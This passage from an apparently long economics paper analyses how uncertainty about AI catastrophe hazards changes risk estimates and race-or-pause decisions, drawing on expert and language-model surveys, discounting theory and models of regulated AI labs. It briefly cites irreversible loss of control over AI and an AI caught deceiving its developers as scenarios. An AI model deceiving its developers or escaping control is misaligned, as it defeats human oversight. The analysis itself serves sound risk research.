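| 1 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 3.9% | 25.6% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 3.9% | 97.3% | 20.7% |

The mean hazard gives a good approximation of the expected risk of catastrophe when the spread is small, but greatly overstates it when the spread is large. At s = 3, the mean hazard implies that catastrophe is almost certain, while the correct probability is one in five. Even a much larger spread would only bring the expected risk towards 50%, because catastrophe would be very unlikely in half of the cases and almost certain in the other half.

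Whether more uncertainty raises or lowers the risk again depends on whether the mean or the median hazard stays fixed. A certain hazard of 0.74% a year gives a 26% risk over 40 years, and spreading the hazard around that mean with s = 2 halves the risk. A certain hazard of 0.1% gives a 3.9% risk, and the same spread around that median more than triples it. A certain hazard of 0.35% would give the same 40-year risk as the lognormal, but the equivalent hazard would differ over another period because the effective hazard falls over time.

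The second-order formula for the Jensen gap is badly wrong here. The variance of the cumulative hazard H over 40 years is 4.7, and half the curvature at the mean is 0.37, so the formula gives a gap of 174 percentage points, while the true gap is 12.4 points. Adding the formula's gap to survival at the mean hazard would give a survival probability of 249%.

The median understates the risk in this example because most cases are fairly safe and a minority are very dangerous. If the median hazard were 3% a year with the same spread in the logarithm, the 40-year risk would be 70% at the median hazard and 62% when averaged over the hazard distribution. Catastrophe would then be likely in the typical case, so the dangerous cases would raise the average by less than the safe ones lowered it. The mean hazard would be 22% a year, implying a risk of 99.99%. Using the mean hazard always overstates the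 risk, while using the median can overstate or understate it.

These differences are large enough to change a decision. With Jones's baseline and γ = 1.3, the cutoff p* is 15.4%. Suppose a planner treats the 40-year risk as if all of it fell on the day of deployment, which overstates the welfare loss because a catastrophe in year 30 leaves the earlier years intact. The planner pauses if they use the 26% risk at the mean hazard, but should race because the correct average risk is 13%, which is below the cutoff.

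### One terrible case cannot count for more than its probability

A case with probability w and hazard h contributes w(1 − e^(−hT)) to the chance of catastrophe. This contribution never exceeds w, however large h is, but the case also contributes wh to the mean hazard, which grows without limit as h rises.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the hazard is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is something much worse.

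| Hazard in the bad case | Mean hazard | 40-year risk at the mean hazard | Expected 40-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.20% | 7.7% | 4.86% |
| 100% a year | 1.1% | 35.6% | 4.88% |
| 1,000% a year | 10.1% | 98.2% | 4.88% |

A hazard can exceed 100% a year because it is a rate, and a hazard of 1,000% a year means that catastrophe would come after about five weeks on average. Raising the hazard in the bad case from 10% to 1,000% a year adds almost nothing to the expected risk, because at 10% the bad case already leads to catastrophe within 40 years 98% of the time. But it raises the plug-in risk, which is calculated at the average hazard, from 8% to 98%. A single respondent with an extreme view could cause the same jump in a model that averages hazards.

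In the lognormal example, the worst hundredth of the hazard distribution supplies 37% of the mean hazard but only about 8% of the expected 40-year risk. Deleting it lowers that risk from 13.1% to 12.3%. The worst tenth, however, supplies 52% of the risk. Catastrophe within 40 years becomes more likely than not at a hazard of roughly 2% or 3% a year. A modeller needs to know how likely the hazard is to be above that level, but does not need a precise estimate of how far above.

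### What researchers answer

Researchers who estimate AI risk usually give a probability instead of a yearly hazard. Jones (2025) cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. He reports medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and means above 10%. His own calculations use a lower range, drawing the one-time extinction risk over the next decade or so from a uniform distribution between 0% and 2%, which is symmetric and has no upper tail.

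AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, asked researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the general question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The 26% therefore contribute at least 6.5 points of the combined mean of 18.2%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a survey from the same month, with answers as high as 100%.

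In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the general question from the 2023 survey (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, and Kauk compared the averages with the researchers' answers.

| Who answered | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
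| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | About a quarter at 25% or more |
| Language models, November 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The researchers' mean is two or three times their median, compared with more than seven times for the lognormal hazard. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much the highest answers can raise the mean.

The mean is also the right summary for a planner who trusts every respondent equally and treats the answers as estimates of a one-time p, because expected welfare then depends only on the mean of p. In Jones's baseline with γ = 1.5, the cutoff is 10.3%. A planner who used the 2024 median of 10% would narrowly choose to race, whereas the mean of 18% would justify a pause.

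Converting the answers to hazards before averaging them understated survival for the two experts at 50% and 90%, and the error would be far larger here. The cumulative hazard is infinite when p is 100%. Kauk notes that the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 100%, so the mean cumulative hazard is infinite and the plug-in chance of survival is zero. By contrast, one answer of 100% among 1,321 can move the mean probability by less than 0.08 percentage points.

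The survey mean probably overstates Jones's p in one respect, because the survey asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", while p covers only the death of everyone. It may understate p in another. Someone who puts the risk at 30% if AI companies race and 5% if governments impose a pause, and thinks the two equally likely, would answer 17.5%, but a planner deciding whether to race needs the 30%. Some estimates do state the condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

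Some other surveys define catastrophe too loosely to supply values of p. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The same article reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

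### Who is in the pool

The mean depends on high answers, so it also depends on who responds. The December 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. If the researchers who did not respond would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. Nobody knows whether their answers would have been higher or lower. Sampling error is much smaller. The 2023 answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, so with 1,321 respondents the standard error of their mean is 0.6 points.

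Smaller and more selective groups give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard talk who answered a similar question before the event. Its explanations for the difference from the researchers include the self-selected audience and a question reworded to ask about "unimpeded" AI development. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews with a dozen current and former AI company employees, in which Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. The interviewers concede that they found people through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

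Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it. If three people had answered 70% and the other 47 had answered zero, the mean would be 4.2% and the median zero. With γ = 2, the planner pauses when the mean is above 4.9%, so one more answer of 70% would lead to a pause.

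The median has its own weakness, since it depends on how people express small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an experiment on estimates of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was about 750,000 times lower, roughly 1 in 15 million, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given some familiar rare events as examples. Unless the high answers also fall, such a change affects the mean much less than the median, because answers of 0.01% and one in a billion both add almost nothing to the mean.

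### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

A survey shows how much people disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the two when analysing predictions of when AI will reach various milestones, by fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers in one step and combining the distributions of different people in another. Estimates of catastrophe risk need the same separation.

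Suppose that experts' median hazards are spread around 0.1% a year with a log standard deviation of 1.6, and that each expert is also uncertain around their own median, with a log standard deviation of 1.2. The variances add, and 1.6² + 1.2² = 4, so the pooled distribution has s = 2 and is the lognormal used above. A modeller who collected only the experts' medians would use s = 1.6, and would get a mean hazard of 0.36% instead of 0.74% and an expected 40-year risk of 9.9% instead of 13.1%.

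How survey answers should be pooled therefore depends on what respondents mean by them. An expert who holds the full lognormal belief and averages over it correctly would report a 40-year risk of 13%. One who reports only the risk in the world they find most plausible might say 4%. If respondents have already averaged over their own uncertainty, adding more to their answers would count it twice. If they haven't, leaving it out makes the pooled risk too low. It isn't clear from the surveys which kind of answer people gave.

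The answers in the 2023 survey happen to be distributed much like the lognormal's catastrophe probabilities over 40 years. The lognormal's probabilities have a median of 3.9%, a mean of 13.1%, a standard deviation of 21 points and a middle 90% from 0.1% to 66%. The researchers' answers have a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, a standard deviation of 23 points and a middle 90% from 0% to 70%. The similarity suggests that s = 2 is a reasonable size for the disagreement. It isn't evidence that the hazard is 0.1% a year, because the survey question had no time limit and the answers are opinions, not measurements.

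A planner also has to choose how to combine different people's probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another says 25%, their average is 13%, while the geometric mean of their odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives 5.5%. For a planner who gives the two experts equal credence, 13% is the correct risk. The lower figure might be defensible if the experts had seen different evidence and the planner wanted to merge it, but the planner would then have to model that evidence, which no survey collects.

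Kauk's language models gave similar answers, but it would be wrong to treat their agreement as confidence. Kauk points out that the 241 answers aren't independent, because they probably reflect the models' training data, so the standard error of 0.3 points that independence would imply for their mean is too small. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The spread between models fell from 5.5 points among older models to 3.4 among newer ones, even though the newer models put higher upper bounds on their own 90% intervals. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, about 13% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. The models' 10% estimate adds little for a planner who already has the human surveys.

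### Random draws miss the worst cases

Modellers who can't average a function exactly often draw random values of the inputs and average the results. This converges slowly when the hazard is skewed. The standard deviation of the lognormal hazard is 7.3 times its mean, so the average of 1,000 random draws has a standard error of 7.3/√1000, or about 23% of the mean. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 540,000 draws.

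The error comes from very rare draws. The worst thousandth of the distribution has hazards above 48% a year and accounts for 14% of the mean. A sample of 1,000 contains one such draw on average, but 37% of samples contain none, and about one in sixteen contains three, which raises the estimated mean by roughly 28%. Most samples therefore give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is much too high. The sample's standard error does little to reveal this, because a sample without the rare draws varies less than the distribution does.

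Putting such an estimate into the survival formula combines sampling error with the error of using the mean hazard in place of its distribution. Estimates within one standard error of the true mean hazard give a 40-year risk of 20% to 31%, and no number of extra draws would bring it to the correct 13.1%. Computing survival for each draw and then averaging is much more accurate. With 1,000 draws, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 5% of the risk, because even an extreme hazard counts as at most one certain catastrophe in the average.

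A short list of scenarios can do even better. Such a list can be made by dividing the lognormal into ten equally likely slices and taking the median hazard from each. The mean of these ten hazards is 0.44% a year, which is 41% too low because the highest is only 2.7%. But their average 40-year catastrophe risk is 12.7%, less than half a percentage point from the correct answer.

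## Long horizons and the growing weight of low-hazard cases

The constant hazard that matches the lognormal forecast over 40 years would understate the risk over four years and overstate it over 400. High-hazard worlds mostly end early, so the worlds that last for centuries are mainly those where the hazard was low all along.

The two hazards of 1% and 3% a year, with equal odds, show how this works. The effective hazard at year t is the average of the possible hazards, with each one weighted by its probability and by its chance of lasting until then:

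effective hazard = Σ w·h·e^(−ht) / Σ w·e^(−ht)

Here w is the probability of each case. The effective hazard starts at the mean, 2%. After 40 years the chance of survival is 67% in the low case and 30% in the high case, so the low case makes up 69% of the surviving probability and the effective hazard is 1.6%. It falls to 1.2% after a century and 1.04% after two, because the low case gains weight while the hazard within each case stays constant.

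The effective hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazard across the remaining cases. This variance starts at 0.0001, so the effective hazard initially falls by 0.01 percentage points a year. The decline slows as the high-hazard case loses weight, and stops when only the lowest-hazard case is left.

### Sozou's hyperbola

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this effect to explain why people in experiments behave as if the hazard to a promised reward fell with the length of the delay. A risk-neutral person should discount the reward exponentially if the hazard is known and constant, but an unknown hazard would produce the observed pattern.

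Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, a machine learning paper, set out the derivation. Suppose the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that its density is (1/k)e^(−h/k). Hazards near zero are the most likely, and there is a long tail of high ones. Expected survival to year t is

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh

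The two exponentials combine into e^(−h(t+1/k)), whose integral over all positive h is 1/(t+1/k). Multiplying by 1/k gives

S(t) = 1/(1+kt)

With k = 1%, the probability of surviving 40 years is 1/1.4, or 71%, a modest difference from the 67% under a certain hazard of 1%. Over 400 years, the probabilities are 20% and 1.8%. The effective hazard is k/(1+kt), which falls from 1% to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.2% after 400.

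If the hazard is exponentially distributed, its standard deviation equals its mean. Tannira and Bettencourt give the formula for the gamma family, which allows any ratio of the two. With mean k and shape parameter n, the probability of surviving to time t is (1+kt/n)^(−n) and the effective hazard is k/(1+kt/n). Sozou's case is n = 1, and as n grows, survival approaches the exponential curve for a known hazard. The table uses a mean hazard of 1% a year.

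| Standard deviation of the hazard | Survival to year 40 | Survival to year 400 | Effective hazard at year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 67.0% | 1.8% | 1.00% |
| Half the mean | 68.3% | 6.3% | 0.91% |
| Equal to the mean | 71.4% | 20.0% | 0.71% |
| Twice the mean | 78.8% | 49.2% | 0.38% |

### The same result for discount rates

Economists know this mathematics better from a debate about climate policy. Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that a planner who doesn't know what interest rate will apply centuries from now should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), rather than the rates. As t grows, the weight of every other case shrinks exponentially relative to the case with the lowest rate, so the effective rate falls steadily towards the lowest possible one.

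Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001) applied the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists, whose answers on the discount rate had a mean of just under 4% and a standard deviation of just under 3%. Even if every economist believes in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions makes the effective rate fall significantly over time. A gamma distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3% gives an effective rate of 1.2% after one century and 0.5% after three.

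The method is disputed for interest rates. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, notes that Britain, France and Norway use it to evaluate long-term policies, but shows that no social preference within the discounted expected utility framework supports it in general. Earlier, two seemingly symmetric ways of handling uncertain rates had given opposite answers. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, found that this conflict disappears when people optimise their consumption plans, and that the long-run rate still falls towards its lowest possible value.

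This dispute doesn't apply to hazards. An interest rate is a price, and its link to welfare depends on how rich people are at the time. By contrast, the chance of being alive in year t is the average of the chances in each case, by the ordinary rules of probability. The only assumption the planner needs is one already made here, that the hazard is independent of consumption.

Disagreement among experts has a different long-run effect if each expert is also unsure of the hazard. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* that a mixture of hyperbolas of the form 1/(1+kt) behaves in the far future like a single hyperbola whose k is the harmonic mean of the individual values. For equally weighted values of 1%, 2% and 3%, the harmonic mean is 1.64%. If three experts were certain of those hazards for AI, only the 1% expert would eventually have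 any influence on expected survival. If each instead held an exponential distribution with their hazard as its mean, the most pessimistic expert would still supply 18% of expected survival in the limit, because even that expert gives some credence to a very low hazard.

### How long to run the AI

Jones's first model turns this effect into a decision. The planner runs the AI for T years, which raises consumption by a factor of e^(gT) and leaves a survival chance of e^(−hT). For simplicity, the model delivers all the growth and all the risk at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. With log utility, growth of 10% and a year of life worth six times consumption, welfare is proportional to

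e^(−hT) × (6 + 0.1T)

Running the AI for one more year adds 0.1 to utility but carries a probability h of losing all utility, which after T years is 6 + 0.1T. The gain equals the expected loss when 6 + 0.1T = 0.1/h, which gives T = 1/h − 60. Jones therefore finds that if the hazard is 1% a year, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to multiply consumption by 55. If the hazard is 2%, the formula gives T = −10, so the planner should not start.

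Now suppose the hazard is 1% or 2% with equal odds. At the mean hazard of 1.5%, the formula gives a stopping time of 6.7 years. To maximise expected welfare, the planner replaces h in Jones's condition with the effective hazard at the moment of stopping, which gives 7.5 years. The later stop raises expected welfare by less than 0.01%, so the plug-in answer is good enough here.

Plugging in the mean hazard isn't good enough when the possible hazards are further apart. If the annual hazard is 0.2% or 2.8% with equal odds, the mean is still 1.5%, and the run that is optimal at that mean still lasts 6.7 years. But the run that maximises expected welfare lasts about 440 years, multiplies consumption by about 10^19 and carries a 79% risk of extinction.

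The number comes almost entirely from the safer case. After 100 years, survival is 82% if the hazard is 0.2% and 6% if it is 2.8%, so the dangerous case hardly affects the decision to run the AI for another year. In the safer case, the best run is 1/0.002 − 60 = 440 years, which yields a utility of 50 with a 41% chance of survival, for a welfare of 20.7, compared with 6 if the AI is never run. The planner in effect gives up the dangerous half of the possibilities, losing 3 units of expected welfare there to gain 7.4 in the other half. The plug-in calculation misses this option because a 440-year run has a welfare of only 0.07 at a hazard of 1.5%.

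Log utility makes the gamble worth taking. Each year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to utility, however rich people already are, so year 400 adds as much as year 1. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so the safer case could at most raise it from 6 to 7, which could not make up for losing the other half.

| γ | Best run at the mean hazard | Hazard of 1% or 2% | Hazard of 0.2% or 2.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
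| 1 | 6.7 years | 7.5 years | 440 years |
| 1.1 | 4.1 years | 4.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |

Raising γ only to 1.1 shortens the run from 440 years to 7.9. Even with log utility, the best run lengthens abruptly as the two hazards move apart, from about 17 years when they are 0.4% and 2.6% to about 269 years when they are 0.3% and 2.7%. The planner stops limiting the damage in the dangerous case and switches from a short run to a long one. The choice therefore depends on a tenth of a percentage point in a hazard that nobody can measure.

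The long run also requires the hazard to stay low. Weitzman allows for interest rates that drift back towards a normal level, and finds that his result then holds only while the low rate persists. Similarly, a hazard of 0.2% supports a 440-year run only if it stays near 0.2% throughout.

### A hazard that never ends

An AI may remain dangerous for as long as it is in use. In Jones's second model, a permanent hazard h then replaces the one-time risk p. If utility is constant at u, welfare is the sum of u·e^(−(r+h)t) over all future years, or

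u/(r+h)

The hazard adds to the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same result in a model with separate risks of individual death and human extinction. They conclude that the more people acknowledge the threat of extinction, the more impatient they become and the less they invest in preventing it.

Welfare is convex in the hazard h, so uncertainty about a permanent hazard raises the expected welfare of racing above its welfare at the mean hazard. This gap grows as the discount rate r falls, because a patient planner puts more weight on distant years, where survival under known and uncertain hazards differs most. The next table shows discounted years of life, using a mean hazard of 1% with AI and zero under a pause.

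| r | Pause | Race, hazard known to be 1% | Race, exponential hazard with mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 66.7 | 92.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90.9 | 201 |
| 0 | Infinite | 100 | Infinite |

Uncertainty raises the value of racing by 8% at a discount rate of 2% and more than doubles it at 0.1%. But as the discount rate falls, the value of racing drops from 72% to 20% of the value of the pause. A lower discount rate therefore widens the Jensen gap without making racing more attractive relative to the pause.

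Uncertainty also weakens Growiec and Prettner's paradox over long horizons. With this exponential distribution, extinction risk adds one percentage point to the discount rate today but only 0.2 points to the rate for a benefit 400 years away. Someone unsure of the extinction risk should therefore discount the distant future less than someone certain that it equals the average.

In Jones's baseline with γ = 2, a planner accepts a known permanent hazard of at most 0.10% a year in exchange for 10% growth. If there is a 90% chance of no hazard and a 10% chance of a positive one, the planner accepts a positive hazard of up to 1.8% a year, which is a mean of up to 0.18% across the two cases. If the probability of a positive hazard is below 4.9%, the cutoff for a one-time risk, the planner accepts it however high it is.

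### Uncertain mortality gains

Longer lives change welfare through the same denominator. In Jones's model, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(h+m)T), where m is the ordinary mortality rate, so survival depends only on h + m. Halving m from 1% to 0.5% a year raised the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2.

The 0.5% is a guess at what AI medicine could achieve. Suppose mortality with AI is instead equally likely to be 0% or 1%, which leaves the mean unchanged. If it is 1%, welfare is 341.7, the same as with no medical gain. If it is 0%, r falls to 1% and welfare is 690.9. The average is 516.3, and the cutoff rises to 1 − 325/516.3, or 37%. A narrower spread, 0.25% or 0.75%, raises the cutoff only to 31%.

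This gap favours racing and, unlike the growth gap, doesn't shrink when utility is bounded. At γ = 2, halving mortality is worth seven times as much as the whole increase in growth.

At very low discount rates, expected welfare is highly sensitive to uncertainty about mortality. When Jones lowers impatience net of births to −0.45%, a certain mortality rate of 0.5% leaves a discount rate of 0.05%, and the cutoff for a singularity exceeds 90% even with γ = 3. If mortality were uncertain in that example, any chance that it was 0.45% or lower, 0.05 percentage points below the certain rate, would make the expected welfare of racing infinite. The planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction.

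The gap between expected welfare and welfare at average inputs can disappear when cures and danger come together. Suppose AI adds a permanent extinction hazard of either 0% or 1% and leaves ordinary mortality at either 0% or 1%, with even odds on each. If the two are independent, their sum ranges from 0% to 2%, and the expected welfare of racing is 400. If AI ends ordinary deaths exactly when it adds the extinction hazard, the sum is always 1% and expected welfare is 341.7, the same as welfare at average inputs. This is the medical version of Jones's worry that the largest benefits come with the greatest risks.

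Assumptions about population matter even more. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently, and his planner counts everyone in it. He shows that the benefit of lower mortality doesn't depend on this growth. If a fixed number of people is born each year, doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. But Growiec and Prettner's formulas show that if births fall enough to keep the population constant, ordinary mortality drops out of the planner's discount rate and only the extinction hazard remains. The same happens if the planner cares about average utility at each date instead of the total. In either case, lower mortality doesn't raise the cutoff.

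Jones points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the mortality gains would justify less risk than these cutoffs suggest.

### What survival teaches

The main objection to the run-length calculation is that nobody has to fix T in advance. A planner who runs the AI year by year can stop at any time, and each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the hazard is low. On this view, the calculation is wrong to model the planner as committing at the start to 7.5 or 440 years.

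Jones's model, taken literally, imposes all the risk at once, so there is no later decision to make. In a version where the AI runs year by year, the objection has a good answer. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, studies a person who divides a stock of wealth over a lifetime of unknown length. He proves that if she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and discounts time at a constant rate, she never wants to change her original plan, whatever the pattern of mortality. Survival does lower her estimate of the hazard, but her plan for year 30 applied only if she was alive then, so she had already taken that evidence into account when she made it.

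In Jones's model, the planner initially chooses T to maximise S(T)·u(T). In year t, the chance of surviving to T is S(T)/S(t), so the planner maximises the same expression divided by a constant, and the best T doesn't change. If the hazard is either 0.2% or 2.8%, a planner who has survived a century is 93% sure it is the lower one and still wants to stop at T = 440 years.

Halevy adds that Weitzman's constant but unknown discount rate does lead to inconsistent choices. A planner learns nothing about which discount rate is right as time passes, so one who recalculates after a century starts again from the average rate and wants a different plan. An unknown hazard avoids this problem because surviving the century is evidence against the high-hazard cases.

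Learning from survival does change the behaviour of a planner who uses the mean hazard. In the same example, this planner initially intends to stop after 6.7 years. By then the mean hazard has fallen to 1.39%, which justifies running until year 12, and the next calculation extends the run to year 17. The planner keeps postponing the end and stops near year 440, the date that maximizing expected welfare would have given at the start.

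If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, its mean is 2%, and welfare calculated at that mean is highest if the AI is never run, as Jones found. Expected welfare is highest with a run of about 440 years, although runs of up to a few decades are worse than not running the AI. A planner who uses the mean hazard therefore refuses the AI and never observes the survival that would have lowered the estimate.

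A plan fixed in advance doesn't already account for other evidence, such as near misses, failed safety tests or an AI caught deceiving its developers. Such evidence could reveal that the hazard is high while there is still time to stop. Suppose one year of running shows whether the hazard is 0.2% or 2.8%. The planner with log utility then stops if it is 2.8% and continues for 440 years if it is 0.2%. Expected welfare rises from 10.4 to 13.3, and the risk of extinction falls from 79% to 31%. With γ = 2, the best policy without such evidence is only 0.005 units better than never starting, while the best policy with it is 0.26 units better.

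Tannira and Bettencourt describe a similar benefit of exploration. In their example, an agent chooses between a known payoff and an unknown option that a single trial will reveal to be good or bad. A patient agent tries the unknown option even if its expected payoff is lower, because if it is good, the agent can choose it in every later round. With AI, a bad trial may also kill the agent, so the gain from learning has to outweigh that risk too. Evidence that arrives before deployment avoids the risk of a fatal trial.

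Survival alone is weak evidence in the early years. One year without a catastrophe raises the probability of the 0.2% hazard from 50% to 50.6%, and ten years raise it to 56%. A decade of safe operation should therefore shift beliefs about hazards in this range only slightly, and most of the fall in the effective hazard comes decades later.

All of this assumes that the true hazard is constant, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps improving. Halevy considers human mortality, where each person's risk of death rises with age but people don't know how frail they are. Survivors learn that they are probably robust, and their effective hazard falls only if this learning outweighs ageing. For AI, suppose the starting hazard follows Sozou's exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, and the true hazard then grows at a constant rate as systems become more capable. If it grows by 1% a year,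 learning exactly cancels the growth and the effective hazard stays at 1%. If it grows by 5% a year, the effective hazard is 3.2% after 40 years and climbs towards 5%, even though survivors have good reason to think the AI was safer at the start than they had feared.

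## Uncertain safety gains from a pause

In the calculations so far, the planner learns about the hazard over time, but waiting does not reduce it. People who argue for a pause expect researchers to learn how to make the next systems safer before anyone builds them. Nobody knows how much a year of such research would achieve, so the benefit of a pause is another uncertain input.

### Hazard that falls with safety knowledge

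This unknown is at the centre of Gan's model of an AI laboratory under regulation. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the monthly danger of operating a model at its present capability, and step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, scales both down:

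hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current system and every later one. How much a month of research adds to S depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety and on a, the unknown productivity of safety research. At a = 1, a month of research with the usual 5% share cuts every later hazard by 8.3%. Giving safety all the computing power makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns to it.

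Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control over AI, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The Project judges that a regime of outside risk assessors and government caps would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power frozen, and sets the productivity of research during the pause to reproduce the 40% risk. The year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Operating the existing system during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% risk.

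The pause has little downside because it comes early. In the scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months, when the systems are strongest. A month of delay at the start therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, net of the hazard from waiting. By month 15.9, the net reduction from delay is zero because the system in operation is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

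Gan describes these numbers as judgments, not estimates. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, 75% is the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. Gan also assumes the mapping from a regulatory regime to a one-year pause, and the fitted productivity depends on that assumption.

### A guarantee needs only the lowest productivity

Before learning the productivity a, the regulator in Gan's model promises that the hazard will never exceed about 4.9% a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could otherwise take the lead. Gan counts a promise as a guarantee if it holds at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, rather than averaging over them. Higher productivity always means less hazard, so it is enough to check the lowest of these values.

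Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory needs S to reach at least 4.05 within 30 months. If a could be below 0.57, no policy can fulfil both promises. If a is at least 0.69, one workable policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the full-speed development path, using the extra accumulated computing power for more safety work. At a = 0.69, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

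A planner who maximises expected welfare needs a probability for each productivity, while Gan's regulator needs only the lower limit. The two can reach very different conclusions. Suppose safety research is either useless or twice as productive as the fitted value, with equal odds. No guarantee is possible, since the useless case breaks the ceiling, yet a year's pause still raises expected survival from 25% to 54%, as the next calculation shows. (In another companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the regulator instead picks the rule whose largest possible shortfall from the best rule is smallest.)

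A hazard ceiling can even reduce the chance of survival. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value and the full-speed risk is still 75%, obeying the ceiling delays development by up to 52 months and makes the risk of catastrophe 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. The total risk is higher because the hazard, though lower in each month, lasts for many more months.

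### How survival bends as protection grows

A simplified version of the model shows the effect of averaging. Let H0 be the cumulative hazard at full speed, and let k now stand for the protection gained from a pause, meaning the amount it adds to S. Ignoring the small hazard during the pause itself, the chance of survival is

exp(−H0·e^(−k))

Write x for the remaining cumulative hazard, H0·e^(−k). The first derivative of survival with respect to k is x·e^(−x), so more protection always helps. The second derivative is

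x(x − 1)e^(−x)

The probability of survival is concave in protection when the cumulative hazard x is below 1 and convex when x is above 1. A cumulative hazard of 1 corresponds to a 63% risk, so someone who puts the full-speed risk below 63% is on the concave part of the curve for any amount of protection. For that person, uncertainty about how much protection a pause adds always lowers the expected probability of survival, compared with a pause that is certain to add the average amount.

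In one part of the curve, the danger is so overwhelming that a little protection hardly matters but a lot might save everyone, so a gamble on protection is attractive. In the other part, the danger is moderate and the first units of protection remove most of it, so further units add little.

The fitted protection from a year's pause is 1.03. In the example of equal odds, protection is 0 or 2.07. With H0 = 1.386, survival is 25% if protection is 0 and 84% if it is 2.07, an average of 54%. Survival at the mean protection is 61%. The table repeats the calculation for other full-speed risks.

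| Full-speed risk | Survival at full speed | Survival after the pause at mean protection | Expected survival after the pause | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96.3% | 94.3% | −2.0 points |
| 25% | 75% | 90.3% | 85.7% | −4.6 points |
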